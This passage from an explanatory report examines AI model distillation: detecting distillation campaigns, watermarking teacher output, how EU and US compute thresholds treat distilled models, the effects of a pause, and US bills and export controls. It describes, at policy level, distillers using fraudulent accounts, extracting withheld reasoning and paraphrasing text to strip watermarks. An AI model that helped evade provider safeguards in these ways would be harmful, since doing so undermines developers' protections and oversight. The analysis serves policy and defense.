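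Detection has sometimes come early enough to be useful. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But banning an account doesn't recover the answers it has already collected, and distillers can spread their requests across many accounts and services. Javaheri and colleagues think existing systems probably recognise most campaigns only afterwards. They still consider analysing many requests together more promising than altering each answer, and call for systems that can do this in real time.

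Better detection also burdens legitimate users. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers often used those routes. Comparing requests over time requires keeping records of them. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, mainly to detect cyberattacks and weapons development, according to ai.rud.is. Customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data would lose some privacy.

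A developer can block a whole subject instead of judging users. Javaheri and colleagues consider this sensible in cybersecurity, where Fable 5's restrictions frustrated Zhipu's attempt. But the restrictions also apply to legitimate security researchers, and a developer can't block programming or mathematics without losing much of its business.

### Marking the student

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the teacher's text that the developer can later look for in a suspected student. It isn't meant to stop the student from learning. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each position, and the teacher slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but a student that trains on enough of the text may pick up a weaker version of the same preference.

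Suppose ordinary text uses the favoured half 50% of the time and the student uses it 52% of the time. Nobody could detect that difference in 100 tokens, but in 10,000 the student would use about 5,200 favoured tokens instead of 5,000. If the tokens were independent, chance would produce a surplus that large only about once in 30,000 tests.

Tang and colleagues' artificial number lists give some reason to think that students can pick up such patterns, since word frequencies alone can leave a trace in a student. A slight preference also does little harm to the answers customers get, because the teacher can still choose the best word when only one will do. But rephrasing the text often destroys a watermark, as Javaheri and colleagues point out, and a rival can do that before training. The absence of a watermark therefore doesn't show that a model learned nothing from the teacher. A developer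 that finds one could use it as evidence in a legal complaint, but the rival would already have the trained model.

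## What does distillation mean for limits on AI capability?

Lawmakers who want to regulate the most powerful AI models mostly identify them by training compute, because more compute usually produces a more capable model and developers can estimate it before training starts. Distillation makes training compute a less reliable guide to capability. If a teacher makes broad training five times more efficient, which is consistent with Epoch AI's tentative estimate, a student trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations and no teacher.

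### How compute thresholds treat distilled models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. A model falls into this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer can show that it is an exception. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on how to count these operations. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

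The count includes the compute a teacher uses to write private training text, even text the developer throws away. If the teacher writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 is included. The count leaves out the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic text and the compute used to train the teacher. But a developer that starts a new model from existing weights has to include the compute that produced those weights.

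Suppose a predecessor took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and its successor takes another 6 × 10²⁴. If the successor starts from the predecessor's weights, the total is 1.4 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. If it starts from random weights and learns from a trillion tokens written by the predecessor, the total is about 6.1 × 10²⁴, assuming the predecessor uses 40 billion parameters per token. The successor trained this way could be as capable as one that starts from the predecessor's weights, but it stays under the threshold.

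Some lawyers read the guidelines differently. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets them as counting the original model's compute toward its distilled variants. The guidelines treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, and they mention distillation in that passage. Both readings could be right if a company's small copies of its own model count as versions of the original, while only the compute used to train a rival's student or a newly pretrained successor counts toward that model.

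The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. That could cover a strong student model trained with little compute, but only after officials have noticed and assessed it.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a company modifying someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate how much the original used, the limit for ordinary general-purpose models is about 3.3 × 10²² operations. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model once on R1's examples took about a fortieth of that. A company could therefore turn an ordinary model into a strong reasoner without taking on these duties.

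California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other major changes. The definition doesn't mention distillation or synthetic data. On one reading, the total includes the operations a model uses to write text during its own RL, but not the operations another model uses to write the same text beforehand.

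New York's legislature tried to cover distillation directly. As first passed, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the student's compute cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. But it applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million training frontier models, so it would have covered large companies' cheaper copies of their own models but not a newcomer that spent $6 million distilling one of those models.

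New York dropped the distillation clause when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the law on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version as copying California's definition almost word for word. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (operations) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
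| Compute a teacher uses to write private training text | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Compute used to train the teacher | Doesn't count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

In both states, the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further laws. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and each year after.

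### What would change if the teacher counted?

Counting the text that a teacher writes usually makes little difference. R1 uses about two operations for each of its 37 billion active parameters to write a token, so the 4 billion tokens in its students' training set took

2 × 37 billion × 4 billion ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ operations

That is about 1/13,000 of the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for R1's training. R1's training compute was less than half of the EU threshold and 4% of the American one.

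The figure grows if the developer discards most of what the teacher writes. With R1 as the teacher and rejected answers as long as accepted ones, the totals would be:

| Answers written for each one kept | Operations | Share of R1's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁰ | 0.007% |
| 100 | 3 × 10²² | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 74% |

Soft targets can also add a lot of compute, because the teacher has to process all of the student's training text. In the pretraining example based on Busbridge and colleagues' formula, the teacher's compute would more than double the student's total. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which seems to include the teacher's compute here.

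The philosopher Toby Ord made a broader argument about thresholds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If developers improve their systems mainly by letting models think for longer when customers use them, training compute is a weaker indicator of what those systems can do. If they use the extra thinking inside the company to produce training material for the next model, the result could be a cycle of amplification and distillation. Under the EU's method, a model's training total includes the compute used to generate private training text but not the compute the model uses to think for customers.

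Including the teacher's own training would have a much larger effect. R1's smallest student has only 1.5 billion parameters, but its total would rise by 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Any student of a teacher above the threshold would also be above it, even a weak model made to run on a phone. Regulators would have to decide how to count merged models too. DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten specialists, and if those specialists share the same pretraining, a simple sum would count that pretraining more than ten times.

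The rule would also be hard to enforce. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so a rival that distilled one couldn't add up the total. Such a rival already has difficulty following the existing EU rule, because it has to estimate the compute the teacher used without knowing the teacher's size. California's review has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model meets the definition, and it is particularly hard to verify which teachers a model learned from. Testing what a model can do avoids these problems, but a developer can't run the test until the model exists.

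### Withheld teachers and published ones

Limiting a model's release slows the spread of capability more than its growth, because the developer can still use the model privately to teach its next one. Epoch AI adds that companies with the most compute can run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research, which could widen their lead even if the difference in compute stays the same.

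Keeping a model private doesn't fully protect it from rivals if its developer sells a student distilled from it. Customers can train their own models on the student's answers, and those models can pick up some of what the student learned from the private model. A developer that wants to keep an ability private has to keep it out of the released student too.

Some rules apply to private models. In California, large developers must assess catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally and normally send the state a summary every three months. EU law is less clear. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as being on the market if a company uses it for internal work that is essential to a product for others. A private teacher model whose answers are used to train a commercial model might meet that test, but the AI Act also excludes models used only for research and development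 before release.

Anyone who has downloaded a model's published weights can keep using the model as a teacher. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Inkling. Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling itself, then first fine-tuned it on text from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. If Kimi learned from American models, some of their abilities may have returned to the United States this way. Cutting off Chinese access to Claude now wouldn't affect the Kimi weights that people already have.

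However, Western developers depend on China for new teacher models. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models. If they did restrict access, existing weights would still work but would gradually fall behind.

Sequoia proposes that American companies sell training rights to approved developers in the US and allied countries. The teachers could be somewhat older models without the most sensitive biological and cyber abilities, and auditors could check how buyers used them. Governments would then have a record, which they now lack, of which developers trained on which models. But Sequoia invests in start-ups that would benefit from cheaper access to good teachers, and the plan would still lead to more capable models outside the leading companies.

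### What would a pause do to followers?

Suppose the leading developers stopped training more powerful models, by agreement or by law, while their rivals carried on. Nobody has tried this, so the evidence about what those rivals would do is indirect.

One argument is that if the leaders paused, followers would stall once they had caught up, because they would have no new methods to copy and no new models to distill. Epoch AI says a developer with less compute can compete by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. Only invention can take it past the leaders, and Epoch AI doubts that developers with less compute invent faster, since many of the most important advances came from companies with plenty of it.

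Kevin Xu, who writes the Interconnected newsletter, thinks that companies relying on distillation don't learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, Interconnects reports. But his argument also suggests that losing their teachers might force them to learn. In Interconnected, Xu calls China's lack of a data industry a market problem, much easier to solve than making advanced chipmaking machines, and expects demand to create the industry. A long pause would give followers time to build it.

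RL could also take followers further, at least where a program can check answers. R1-Zero learned to reason without a teacher, and several of the students described earlier surpassed their teachers using a verifier. Followers would probably do worse in fields without reliable verifiers, and they couldn't get missing facts from RL.

Suppose the leaders pause for a year while a follower three months behind keeps working. The follower moves at the leaders' usual pace until it catches up, then at a third of that pace because it has no better teachers. By the end of the year, it would be roughly three months ahead. If it slowed to a tenth of the pace instead, it would be about four weeks ahead. The leaders' actual lead at the start could also be larger than the public lag, because they could have unreleased models.

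*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a related worry from Congressman Pat Harrigan. He thinks that China is deliberately staying 6 to 12 months behind, spending 5–10% as much as American companies and saving its resources. If the American industry faltered, China could spend heavily and overtake it. Harrigan was talking about a market downturn, but a pause could create the same opening. He gives no evidence that China has such a plan, and a shortage of chips would also explain why Chinese companies spend less.

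The pause's scope would matter as much as its length. If it only banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, even the leaders could keep improving smaller models through distillation and RL. If it left current models on sale, followers could keep collecting those models' answers. Withdrawing the models would stop that, but followers would still have the text they had already collected and every open-weight teacher.

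Supporters of rules against distillation link them to safety. Congressman George Whitesides argues that each month the US keeps its advances from rivals gives it more time to build safeguards. A larger lead would let American companies slow down for longer without being overtaken, but they could just as easily use it to move faster.

### American laws and proposals

The US has no law specifically against distillation. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the main proposal, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, on April 15, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the federal government to pass it.

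Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains how the bill would work. The government would have 180 days to identify the foreign organisations behind large distillation campaigns and the companies that supply them with fraudulent accounts. It would publish a list of the attackers, and a committee of officials would then vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can supply to foreign organisations. The president could also freeze the attackers' assets, but wouldn't have to. Just Security thinks this discretion is useful because the president could offer to withhold sanctions if the company stopped.

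Members of Congress have proposed several other measures:

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have the federal standards agency NIST define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance on preventing them | New House bill |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bar federal agencies from using Chinese AI models or buying software built on them | Introduced October 1 |
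| Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defense bill | Bar the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from them | Proposed |

Office of Senator Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) presents another bill that responds to distillation campaigns.

Unlike the compute thresholds, Section 1651 depends on which models a student learned from. Its definition of a derived model includes distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The section might therefore exclude some American models from Pentagon work. Inkling learned partly from Kimi, and Interconnects says Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese ones. Whether the ban would cover them depends on what officials mean by "substantially".

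The executive branch has mostly relied on warnings. In April, the White House promised in a memo to share information with American developers, help them build defenses and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The State Department reportedly told diplomats to raise the issue abroad and sent a formal message to Beijing. According to Zhou, by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. AI adviser David Sacks has suggested that companies' own defenses could make government action less urgent.

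### Can chip controls close the gap?

FDD Action (2026), which supports Huizenga's bill, calls distillation a loophole in chip export controls because it lets China copy American models instead of training its own. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the White House connect its distillation policy with access to chips. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic also cited distillation when it called for tighter export controls in July.

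Chip controls can do little to stop imitation. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on one pass over R1's 800,000 examples would take about 450 hours on a single Nvidia H100 running at half its peak speed, or a little over two days on eight. By comparison, Alibaba's RL on a model a quarter of that size took about 18,000 GPU hours. Controls would have more effect on pretraining and RL, which followers need to surpass their teachers.

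Congress is close to tightening limits on chip exports. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defense bill. One would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months.

### The case against broad rules

In *The distillation panic*, a May 2026 Interconnects essay, Lambert argues that politicians have confused distillation, a standard research method, with the way some Chinese companies gain access to closed models. He would call the use of false identities and attempts to extract hidden reasoning "jailbreaking or abuse" rather than distillation. University researchers and small companies also train on closed models' outputs, often in a grey area of the terms of service. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether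 xAI had distilled OpenAI's models.

Lambert doesn't expect Congress to ban open models outright, but thinks vague rules could make Chinese ones too risky for Americans to use. Academics and smaller companies would lose the most, because replacing those models would take at least six months. Meanwhile, Chinese companies would probably keep distilling.

Lambert also shows that it is hard to define which models count as distilled. A developer might use GPT to write training examples for a small model that converts PDFs into text, use that model to process a huge collection of documents, and then train a new model on the result. GPT influenced the new model, even though the new model may never have been trained on any text GPT wrote. A rule based on a model's ancestry would need to define how indirect that influence must be before it no longer counts.

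Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that distillation isn't theft under current American law. Copyright generally doesn't protect text written by an AI alone, and answers that any customer can get hardly qualify as trade secrets. Breaking a company's terms of service usually isn't hacking, although using a false identity to get around a ban might be. Sokhansanj would therefore target fraudulent access.

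The trade-secret argument looks weaker now than when Sokhansanj made it in July. Sokhansanj said the case would be different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had. In September, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had recovered reasoning it normally withholds. No court has yet decided whether that makes a difference.

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation doubts that existing laws are strong enough against large campaigns backed by a foreign state. It supports new legislation but wants changes to protect legitimate research. It warns that a distilled model may gain a leading model's abilities without its safeguards.

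Both critics and supporters of Huizenga's bill want developers to share more information about attackers. American companies have been cautious about sharing because antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. Just Security suggests that the government publish guidance like its 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. Such guidance would help companies block fraudulent accounts without restricting anyone else's research.

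Just Security supports sanctions but warns that they could cause legal problems for American companies that host Chinese developers' models or have built products on them. Sokhansanj wants the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to find out first how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities, and whether open-weight models could already provide the same help. If they could, cutting off access to closed teacher models would do little to stop those abilities from spreading.
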